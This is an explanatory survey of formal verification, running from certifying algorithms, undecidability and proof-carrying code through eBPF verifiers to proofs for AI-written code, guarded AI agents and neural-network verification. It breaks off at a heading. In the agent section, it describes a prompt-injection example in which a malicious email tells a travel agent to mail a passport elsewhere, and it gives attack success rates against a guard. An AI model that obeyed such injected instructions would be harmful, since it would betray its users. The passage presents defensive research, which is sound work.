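# Correctness and checkable proofs of correctness in AI verification

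## Having a property and being able to prove it

Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a program or circuit behaves as it should. It dates from the late 1960s, and researchers now apply it to neural networks and to the code and mathematics that AI systems write. Everyday talk of "verified" systems blurs the difference between having a property and being able to prove it, which is central to much of the field. A program may never crash, or an image classifier may keep its answer whenever a few pixels change, even if nobody can prove this to a sceptical outsider.

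*Object-level correctness* means that a system has a stated property, whether or not anyone can prove it. The *specification* is the formal statement of that property, and a *certificate* is evidence for it that someone else can check by a fixed procedure. The *producer* supplies the system and its certificate. The *consumer* checks the certificate before relying on the system, usually by running a *checker*, a program that accepts or rejects certificates.

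*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes this arrangement for ordinary algorithms. A conventional program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust that y is right. A certifying program also returns a witness w, and a checker examines x, y and w together. The paper's first example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If they can, the witness is such a colouring. Otherwise, it is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, since two neighbouring points on such a loop must share a colour. The user only needs to understand that an odd loop rules out a colouring, not why every network without a colouring contains an odd loop.

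A *verifier* is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample itself, and it may or may not output a certificate. (Cryptographers use the word for the party that checks the proof.) A checker or verifier is *sound* if everything it accepts is true, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is true. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

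The last term is the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish the property it certifies. It includes the checker but not the proof, or the person or machine that found the proof, because a sound checker rejects any bad proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes on a widely used proof assistant, conclude that an AI's search for a proof can be as complicated and unreliable as one likes, provided that a small checker decides whether to accept the result. The trusted base also always includes the specification. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, set out to build the smallest useful checker for safety proofs about machine code, and got the trusted base below 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 only define "safe", mostly by describing how the processor executes its instructions.

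### A factorisation

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers of the form 2^p − 1 that he took to be prime, and 2^67 − 1 was among them. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, as PrimePages' *193707721* recounts, but he did so without finding any factors. His method detects that a number has factors and gives no hint of what they are. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole supplied them in 1903:

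2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, first searched the natural numbers up to sixteen million for a factor of 2^67 − 1 and found none. He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, a² − b², which factors as (a − b)(a + b). By working out which remainders a could leave on division by various small numbers, he narrowed the main candidates for a to the series 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384, and x = 287 worked. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole later said the effort took "three years of Sundays". When he presented the result to the American Mathematical Society, he silently worked out 2^67 − 1 on the board and multiplied the two factors beside it.

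Cole's two factors are a certificate that the number is composite, and the checker is one long multiplication. A listener who had never heard of quadratic residues could follow it without relying on Cole's honesty or skill. The number was already composite in 1644, long before Cole presented the factors in 1903. The certificate proves only that the number is composite, and the multiplication is no evidence that the two factors are themselves prime.

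### Truth and acceptance

A property can be true or false, and a checker can accept a certificate for it or not, which gives four cases.

| | The checker accepts a certificate | The checker accepts none |
|---|---|---|
| **The property is true** | "2^67 − 1 is composite", with Cole's two factors | "2^67 − 1 is composite", before anyone had the factors |
| **The property is false** | A "proof" of a false statement, in a logic with one bad axiom | "2^61 − 1 is composite": the number is prime, so every proposed pair of factors fails |

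The top right and bottom left cells are the troublesome ones. In the top right, the property holds but the consumer cannot learn this from the checker. Sometimes nobody has looked hard enough for a certificate yet. Sometimes the producer gives faulty evidence for a true claim. Cole, for example, calls Paul Seelhoff's earlier proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime "hardly satisfactory", then reports verifying the fact himself by another computation. A rejected certificate is therefore no evidence that the property fails. In other cases, no certificate exists for the checker in question.

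The bottom left cell is more dangerous, because the consumer goes ahead and relies on the system. It can arise only through a fault in the trusted base. Appel and colleagues show that this fault can be as small as one extra declaration in their logical framework. If the declaration introduces a constant that counts as a proof of any formula, the checker accepts a proof of falsehood even though the checker itself has no bug. They therefore insist that the axioms and the statement of the theorem reach the checker by a trusted route, and that only the proof come from the producer.

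A wrong specification does similar damage. Suppose a programmer requires only that a sorting routine's output be in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so a sound checker will rightly accept a proof that it does, even though the routine doesn't sort. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk and say that a proof assistant's *kernel*, the small part that checks whether a proof is valid, cannot guard against it at all. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, raises the same concern about the many AI-written proofs in Lean. He worries less about bugs in Lean than about the chance that someone has encoded a different theorem from the one intended.

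For most interesting properties of programs, no checker can be both sound and complete. Designers usually keep soundness and give up completeness, because a checker that rejects some good programs wastes its users' time and deprives them of some useful software, whereas one that accepts a bad program fails at its only purpose.

### Why some true properties escape every checker

No verifier can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program ever crashes. If one could, it could also determine whether any program M halts on any input i. It would only need to check a new program that simulates M on i and crashes on purpose if the simulation finishes, because this program crashes exactly when M halts on i. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine whether M halts on i for every M and i.

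Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Call a property of programs non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property, if that property depends only on input/output behaviour. (For the example above, a crash counts as an output.) *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which one can check by inspection.

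The same paper concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI, one able to run any computation, is undecidable. This is true of the whole class of such systems, but it is easy to read too much into it. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. People can still prove properties of particular programs, and they routinely do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI models and stresses the word "arbitrary" for this reason. It recommends building systems from parts with proved properties. One of its constructions wraps a model that always halts in a filter. A judge function inspects each output, and the system replaces any it disapproves of with a harmless default, so the judge approves of everything that comes out. The difficulty is then in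 writing the judge, which is again a specification problem.

Verifiers have to find the answer unaided, but the same limit applies to checkers that receive a certificate from a producer who knows why the program is safe. For every sound checker, there is some program that never crashes but has no certificate the checker accepts. To see why, suppose a checker were both sound and complete for the property "never crashes", so that it accepted some certificate for every program that never crashes. Given a program, we could then alternate between two searches. The first runs the program on all possible inputs, a few steps at a time, and watches for a crash. The second goes through all possible strings of text in order of length and gives each to the checker. If the program can crash, the first search eventually finds a crash, and if it cannot, the second eventually finds a certificate the checker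 accepts. We would therefore always learn in finite time whether the program can crash, which Turing's result shows is impossible.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, is the counterpart for arithmetic, and older than either result. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine can tell whether a given text is a proof. The theorem, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, covers any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic: there are statements in the language of F that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's method produces such a statement mechanically from a description of F, and the statement has a simple form. It asserts that every natural number passes a certain test, where a program can run the test on any one number. This gives a concrete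 inhabitant for the top right cell of the table. Write a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and crashes at the first failure. If F is consistent the program runs forever without crashing, and F contains no proof that it does. (A second theorem, on a system's inability to prove its own consistency, matters for proof checkers that people try to prove correct.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unprovability is always relative to one formal system, and that a statement F cannot prove is trivially provable in the system that adds it as an axiom. The program's safety can therefore be proved in an extended system, but the consumer then has to decide whether to trust the new axiom. Adding axioms can shrink a gap in completeness, but it enlarges the trusted base, and no single extension closes the gap, because the incompleteness theorem applies to the extended system too. The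 theorem does not apply to every system. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers.

### Counterexamples and proofs of absence

These impossibility results do not apply to many AI systems. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always halts, and its input has a fixed length of L bits. Melo and colleagues note that one could therefore decide any property of its outputs by trying all 2^L inputs, given a judge that also halts. The only obstacle is the number of inputs, which is far too large to try them all even for an image of modest size.

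"No input within this distance changes the classifier's answer" is a claim about every input in a region. A single input that changes the answer refutes it, and anyone can confirm the refutation by running the network once. If the claim is true, there may be no comparably short proof of it.

Complexity theory makes the distinction between having a property and being able to prove it precise. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast checker accepts. "Short" and "fast" mean bounded by a polynomial in the size of the question. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names is enough to prove that such a group exists, because a checker only has to confirm that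 each of the 44,850 pairs are friends. If no such group exists, nobody knows how to show this much faster than by trying every group of 300.

Questions for which every "no" has a short certificate form the class coNP. The friendship question, for groups of any size, is among the hardest in NP, so all its "no" answers have short certificates if and only if NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of questions that fast algorithms can answer, differs from NP, and P versus NP was still open in December 2026.

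Particular problems can still have short proofs of absence, as the odd loop shows for colouring with two colours. With three colours, the problem is as hard as the friendship problem, and nobody knows a short certificate that would cover every negative answer. Verifying neural networks is also hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. An input that violates the property is a short certificate that the property fails, whereas proving safety means proving that no such input exists.

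Until October 2026, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to sharpen such hardness claims. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is a fixed positive number. This is false. OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows like n · log log n / √(log n), more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, along with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which a Claude model found and which also has a Lean formalisation. Arguments that checking AI systems must take exponential time can no longer rely on the hypothesis, though their conclusions may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*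 (2026) observes.

In principle, the refutation does affect proofs of absence. When the new algorithm runs on a formula with no satisfying assignment, the record of the run is a proof that none exists, and its length grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any constant c > 0. That length is still far more than polynomial, so the result brings us no closer to proving NP = coNP. It also has no practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation paper's parameters that the version attaining the stated bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that any computer could store. Szeider also compared the Lean statement with the theorem in the refutation paper, which a kernel cannot do, and found that it correctly states the intended result with a somewhat weaker bound.

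### Tests, opinions and signatures

Producers commonly offer consumers three other kinds of evidence, all of which are sometimes called certification. A test result is the closest to a certificate. A failing test does certify that the program has a bug, since anyone can run it again. A passing test establishes the property only for the inputs tried. McConnell and colleagues repeat the standard objection that testing can prove the presence of errors but never their absence, and they cite the division error in Intel's Pentium processor. Their own remedy is also limited, because a witness shows only that a particular output is correct for a particular input. The program may still fail on the next input, but the consumer will find out when it does.

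Relying on an auditor's opinion means trusting the auditor, who may have excellent reasons for the conclusion but doesn't provide a procedure for checking it. In his book on number theory, Lucas announced that his calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were composite. He was right about the first, but the second is prime. Both claims came from the same expert on the same page, so a reader could tell which was right only by redoing the calculations. If Lucas had printed factors for both numbers, a reader could have found the mistake with one multiplication. An opinion can still cover things that nobody knows how to specify, such as whether a company's engineers are careful, and may be the best evidence available about them.

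A digital signature is strong, checkable evidence that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this sequence of bytes. The word "certificate" can cause confusion here, because in web security it means a file that ties a key to a name. A signature establishes origin, so a reputable company can sign a program that crashes and the signature will still be valid. With a proof of safety, by contrast, the consumer can run code from a stranger, as long as the proof is about that code and the checker accepts it.

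## Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) showed how an operating system could safely run machine code from an untrusted source. In this method, called proof-carrying code, the producer attaches a formal proof of safety to the program, and the consumer, here the operating system, checks the proof once before running the program.

Their consumer was an operating system kernel, the core program that can access all of a computer's memory (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Their main test case was the packet filter, a small routine that an application installs to select the network packets it needs. A filter examines every packet that arrives, so it should run inside the kernel, where it is fastest. But a faulty filter there could overwrite any part of memory. The usual remedies slowed filters down. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF)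 interpreted each filter one instruction at a time and checked every memory access. Software fault isolation inserted checks into the machine code itself. Programmers could also write filters in a safe language such as Modula-3, but then the kernel's safety depended on the compiler being correct.

### From instruction to proof

The consumer first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains axioms and inference rules for proofs, a precondition describing what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the code, and a verification-condition generator. This program reads machine code and outputs a logical formula, the safety predicate, which is provable only if the code never violates the policy.

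Necula and Lee define "breaking the rules" using an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha processor that tests every memory access. It reads from an address a only if rd(a) holds, meaning that a is safe to read, and otherwise gets stuck. A program is safe if the imaginary processor never gets stuck while running it. The real Alpha makes no such tests, but if someone proves that every test would succeed, both processors run the program identically and the tests are unnecessary.

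For packet filters, the precondition says that register r1 holds the packet's address and r2 its length in bytes, that the length is at least 64 and below 2^32, and that

for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + i).

Suppose a filter needs the eight bytes that start at offset 64. Short packets don't have them, so the filter checks the length first:

```
1   SUBQ r2, 72, r4     r4 := r2 − 72
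2   BLT  r4, L1         if r4 is negative, jump to L1
3   LDQ  r0, 64(r1)     r0 := the 8 bytes at address r1 + 64
L1  RET                 return
```

The generator works backwards and computes what must be true before each instruction. Nothing has to be true before the return. Before line 3, the condition is rd(r1 + 64). Before line 2, it is "if r4 ≥ 0, then rd(r1 + 64)", since a negative r4 skips the read. Line 1 sets r4 to r2 − 72, so the generator substitutes that expression and gets "if r2 − 72 ≥ 0, then rd(r1 + 64)". The safety predicate is the statement that the precondition implies this condition for all values of the registers and memory.

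The producer now has to prove the predicate. The proof assumes the precondition and r2 − 72 ≥ 0. Because r2 is below 2^32, the processor's 64-bit subtraction cannot wrap around and give the wrong sign, so r2 is at least 72, and 64 < r2. Since 64 is also a multiple of 8, setting i = 64 in the precondition gives rd(r1 + 64), which completes the proof.

Necula and Lee encode such proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language. Each formula A has a corresponding type, "proof of A", and a proof of A is an expression of that type. The rule that infers B from "A implies B" and A becomes a function that takes a proof of each and returns a proof of B. Applying it to proofs of the wrong formulas is a type error, like passing a date to a function that expects a number. Checking a proof therefore means type-checking an expression, and Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages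 of C.

When the kernel receives a program, it runs the generator on the code to compute the safety predicate for itself. It then checks that the enclosed expression has the type "proof of this predicate". If it does, the kernel loads the code and can run it any number of times without further checks.

### Why tampering is harmless

The scheme uses no signatures or encryption, so an attacker can alter the program on its way to the kernel. But the kernel computes the predicate from the code it receives and accepts only a proof of that predicate. Suppose the attacker deletes lines 1 and 2 of the example. The predicate becomes "the precondition implies rd(r1 + 64)", which is false because the packet may be only 64 bytes long. No proof of it exists, so the kernel rejects the program.

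Some changes to the code leave it safe. If the attacker uses r5 instead of r4 in the first two lines, the generator produces the same predicate, so the old proof still works. Changing the offset in line 3 from 64 to 56 is also safe, but the old proof is about offset 64, so the kernel rejects the program unless someone supplies a new proof. Altering only the proof cannot get unsafe code accepted, because the altered proof either proves the same predicate or fails to type-check.

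The proof guarantees only that the code follows the policy, so an attacker could still substitute a filter that discards every packet and attach a valid proof that it never touches forbidden memory.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in Alpha assembly language and measured them on a 175 MHz machine.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size including proof | Time to check |
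|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. On a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network, BPF's interpreted filters were about ten times slower than the proof-carrying ones. The proof-carrying filters also ran about 25% faster than filters with software fault isolation, even though the fault-isolated filters followed a looser policy that let them read the whole 2,048-byte block around a packet.

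Checking the proof takes time only once. For the TCP filter, the faster code made up that time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

### Shrinking the trusted base

The kernel no longer had to trust the producer or the compiler, but it still relied on several unproved components. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, lists the verification-condition generator, the logical axioms, the typing rules and the proof checker. The generator was the largest, with 23,000 lines of C in a later implementation by Cedilla Systems. If the generator has a bug, the consumer may check a valid proof of the wrong formula.

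Researchers added the typing rules when they extended the method to compiled programs. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* uses types to describe the data that a program handles. One rule is, roughly, that if x is the address of a pair, then the memory at x holds the pair's first component and the next location holds the second. Rules like this make proofs short, and a compiler can often derive the proofs from the types in the source program. But the checker takes the rules as axioms. Their soundness proofs were done on paper, sometimes only for a simplified version of the type system.

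Appel's foundational version removes both the generator and the typing rules from the trusted base. It starts by defining each machine instruction, in ordinary higher-order logic, as a relation between the machine's state before the instruction and its state after. For a load instruction, for instance, the relation requires that the given address be readable, that the destination register afterward hold the contents of that address, and that nothing else change. If the address is not readable, no next state exists. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

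This definition applies directly to the list of numbers that makes up the machine code, so the consumer doesn't need a program to translate the code into a formula. The producer can still reason with types, but has to prove each typing rule as a lemma. To allow this, Appel treats a type as a set of values in memory, so that the rule about pairs becomes an ordinary mathematical statement. Producers can invent a new type system, since they send its justification with the program.

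Appel and colleagues later achieved a trusted base of under 2,700 lines with this version. Apart from the specification, the base is 803 lines of C, of which only 167 check types and 428 parse the input. SpecialJ, which applied the older kind of proof-carrying code to Java programs, had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and conventional Java systems had between 50,000 and 200,000.

This makes more work for the producer. A sample set of lemmas for proofs about programs on the Sparc processor came to 287,285 lines when written out in full, and type-checking it took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz PC. Many programs could share these lemmas, but 9.4 seconds is still far longer than the one or two milliseconds for a packet filter.

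### Why the method did not spread

Necula and Lee called automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to widespread use of proof-carrying code. Packet filters were a favourable case because they contain no loops. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass, and their theorem prover could not find invariants. Necula and Lee had to write them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, though this was worth the effort because the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version. Even for the filters, the prover sometimes stopped until the programmer supplied a fact as simple as "r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0". Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of a program, although theirs did not.

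Producers got only modest benefits in return. The filter policy placed no condition on a filter's return value, so the proof did not show whether the filter picked the right packets. The framework allowed stronger policies, such as a requirement to release every lock, but someone would have had to write them and prove that the code met them. Safe languages already gave programmers most of the memory safety without requiring them to write proofs, and many programmers probably found somewhat slower programs acceptable.

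### Linux and eBPF

Linux's eBPF system, a descendant of BPF, lets users load small programs into the kernel for networking, monitoring and security. The kernel checks each program with its own verifier, rather than requiring the user to supply a proof as proof-carrying code does. The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the range of values that each register might hold. It accepts the program only if it can establish that all memory accesses are safe and that the program terminates.

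This means less work for producers, but the whole verifier becomes part of the trusted base. Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, point out that its complexity and frequent updates keep introducing soundness bugs. The verifier also rejects many safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up n bytes, and the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − n, so both fit. But the verifier tracks the two sizes separately, each as a range from 0 to 800, so it calculates that their sum might be 1,600 and rejects the program.

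In November 2025, Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed that user programs supply proofs for only these cases. The kernel's verifier runs as before. When it cannot establish some safety condition C on a path, it sends the formula "the program takes this path and C fails" to the user's side. An automatic solver there, with more than 500,000 lines of code, looks for a proof that the formula is contradictory. The kernel does not have to trust the solver, because it checks the returned proof with a checker of about 5,000 lines. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues its analysis.

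With this system, called BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. Even simple facts can need long proofs. In one of Sun's examples, the solver had to prove that a calculation, which can only yield 0 or −134, never yields −136. Its proof has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

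In a first reply, the eBPF maintainer Starovoitov (2025), in *Re: [PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, observed that many of the rejected programs fail in similar ways and asked what other gaps there were. If a few patterns account for most rejections, developers could extend the verifier to handle those patterns instead of relying on proofs.

BCF's safety depends on its 5,000-line checker, in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs, including serious ones, while formalising it. The checker accepted whatever equation the user supplied for some proof steps, which made up 7.2% of the steps in BCF's own evaluation. Another bug was in a rule for comparing two products that share a factor. The rule is correct for ordinary integers, but fixed-width arithmetic wraps around, so 64 × 2 is −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. Since anything follows from a falsehood, Cai and colleagues could use the rule to build a 13-step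 certificate that "refutes" every formula. A kernel with BCF's checker accepted their forged certificates.

Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid refutations. It gave the same result as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files from real projects and was 1.3 times as fast overall. The kernel's safety still depends on the correctness of the part of its verifier that writes the formulas, the C compiler, and the formal descriptions of machine arithmetic and the kernel's interfaces.

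Other researchers want to move the whole search out of the kernel, as in the 1996 design. An earlier attempt, ExoBPF, produced very large proofs, and Cai and colleagues report that its developers disbanded the project. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their code, which is verified in user space, and the kernel needs only a lightweight proof checker for the compiled program. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes certificates that contain the loop invariants, so the kernel never has to search for them. Fink's prototype covers a subset of eBPF, and its results are preliminary. One open problem is how to maintain a safety policy while the kernel's interfaces keep changing.

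### Proofs attached to AI-written code

With language models, proofs take much less effort to produce. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, with a template and human guidance, developed a substantial compiler proof in the Rocq proof assistant over about 96 hours. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent proved all 217 lemmas it was given about Rust's standard libraries. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) presents an agent that writes certificates for C programs, including Linux kernel modules.

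A proof that takes little effort is still useful only if it proves something that matters. *P$^{3}$* (2026) goes well beyond memory safety by considering AI-written programs that come with a Lean proof of correctness, but it warns that specification risk remains.

When a model rewrites an existing program, the old program can serve as the specification. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs and asked for checkable proofs that the two programs in each pair behave alike. When the models received no feedback, the checker accepted between 36% and 94% of their proofs, depending on the model. When they could revise their proofs using its feedback, the overall acceptance rate rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. An accepted proof could still be incomplete, because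 the format lets a model leave claims as explicit assumptions, and some models left most of the argument that way. A consumer would have to read and believe those assumptions before relying on the rewrite.

### Proofs attached to agents' actions

AI agents act through tool calls, such as requests to send an email or make a payment. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), every call must come with a Lean proof. The parties first agree on a formal contract. A program called the Airlock then has the same role as the kernel in Necula and Lee's work. It computes what the agent must prove, based on the contract, a model of what each tool can do and the information available to the agent. It makes the call only if the proof passes the check.

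In one example, an agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. A malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. If the agent obeys, it has to prove that this address is an approved recipient, which is false, so the Airlock blocks the call. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the attack, and nobody has to prove anything about the neural network that chose the action.

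Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold throughout, however the agent behaves, as long as the Airlock works and the tool models cover everything the real tools might do. The contract must also match what the parties intend, since one that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates permits a useless trip. The researchers checked their theorems in Lean but ran no practical evaluation, so it is unknown how often agents would find the proofs in time or how much useful work they would complete.

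Several related systems use the terms of proof-carrying code but don't have the agent supply a proof. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the agent only describes its intended action in a fixed format and the host's solver does the reasoning, which is closer to eBPF. The certificates in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) are audit records of decisions and human approvals. They may be useful for accountability, but they don't prove that an action is safe. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes Lean checks for financial agents and cites an average time of 5 microseconds. That figure comes from earlier work and measures the time to run an access-control model on one input, not the time to check a proof.

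Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, need no proof for each call because their rules are simple enough for a program to evaluate directly. They proved once, in Lean, that this program decides every case as the formal policy requires. They then tested it with five small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service tasks. Unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. Guarded agents made none, which follows from the design because the same policy blocks the calls and defines the violations. As a more independent measure, a language model judged whether the agents had broken the original written rules. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 5.6% of guarded ones, so the formal policy evidently missed some of what the written rules require.

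On a second benchmark, which tests resistance to attack, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the researchers had let the agents read data but not change it.

Sankar and colleagues do use individual proofs to repair blocked calls. When a call has a forbidden argument, such as an amount that exceeds a budget, a search in Lean looks for a nearby permitted argument and returns it with a proof that Lean's kernel checks. On recorded cases, the search repaired 88 of 252 such calls, with a median time of 2 milliseconds. The live system does not yet run this search. If it did, each repaired call would still have to pass the ordinary check, because the proof holds only for the circumstances in which the search found the repair.

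## Neural network verifiers and the proofs they can produce

A neural network verifier takes a trained network and a specification, and tries to prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. A guard such as the Airlock instead checks an agent's actions, without examining the network that produced them.

### Local robustness

The most common specification is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call a network f robust around an input x̂ if

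for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars measure distance, and ε and δ are small constants. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so the scores may move as long as the same class stays on top. For classifiers, the usual condition is therefore

for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than c,

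where c is the correct class of x̂ and ‖x − x̂‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. With ε = 2/255, each colour value of each pixel can move up or down by two of its 255 steps, independently of all the others. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the region contains up to 5^3072 images even if we count only whole steps.

The definition is local because it concerns one input. A proof for one photograph of a truck doesn't cover another photograph. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

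Other specifications also combine a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories. One property is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict".

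### Bounds and case splits

Consider a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1. Two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is their difference:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), y = a − b.

The output is always 0. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 0.5.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. It computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Here a and b both lie in [0, 1], so y lies in [−1, 1]. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the method does not use the fact that a and b come from the same x.

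Verifiers can retain some of this information by bounding each unit with straight lines. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) explains DeepPoly, a widely used method that does this. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above 0. These bounds give y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0, which still only shows that y is at most 1. But every line αx with α between 0 and 1 also lies below the graph. Choosing α = 1/2 for b gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, which is just enough. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

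But no slope gives a bound below 1/2, so the true claim that y ≤ 0.4 remains unproved. To prove it, the verifier has to consider two cases. If x ≥ 0, both units output x, so y = x − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both units output 0, so y is again 0.

Verifiers combine the two ideas in a method called *branch and bound*. They first compute bounds for the whole region. If these are inconclusive, they pick a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative, split the problem into those two cases, and compute tighter bounds for each. They continue until the bounds prove the property in every case or they find an input that violates it. Once the sign of every unit's input is fixed, the network is linear on the remaining region, and linear programming can decide the case exactly. With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, the method is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks.

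The number of cases can double with every split. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which allows up to 2^300 cases, so verifiers depend on good bounds to settle most of them early. Verifiers can also split the input region if the network has few inputs, but this is infeasible for an image with 3,072 inputs. In the toy network, splitting [0, 1] at 0.5 lets interval arithmetic prove y ≤ 0.5 on each half.

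### Evidence for "holds"

When a verifier finds an input that violates the property, that input proves the violation. When it finds that the property holds, it usually outputs only that verdict, and the output would be the same if a bug had made it skip one case out of a million. Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that researchers had already found errors in several such tools, and that rounding in long computations can also make a verdict wrong.

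Developers of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, had the same problem with the answer "unsatisfiable". They solved it by having the solver log its reasoning in steps that a much smaller program can check. Take four clauses:

p or q; p or not q; not p or q; not p or not q.

The solver can log the new clause "p". The checker tests this clause by assuming that p is false. The first clause then requires q to be true and the second requires it to be false, so p must be true. With p true, the third and fourth clauses contradict each other in the same way, which completes the refutation. The checker only follows forced consequences, without searching for which clause to use next.

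Such logs can be very large. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can colour the numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found a colouring for n = 7,824 and used a SAT solver to prove that none exists for n = 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

### Farkas certificates

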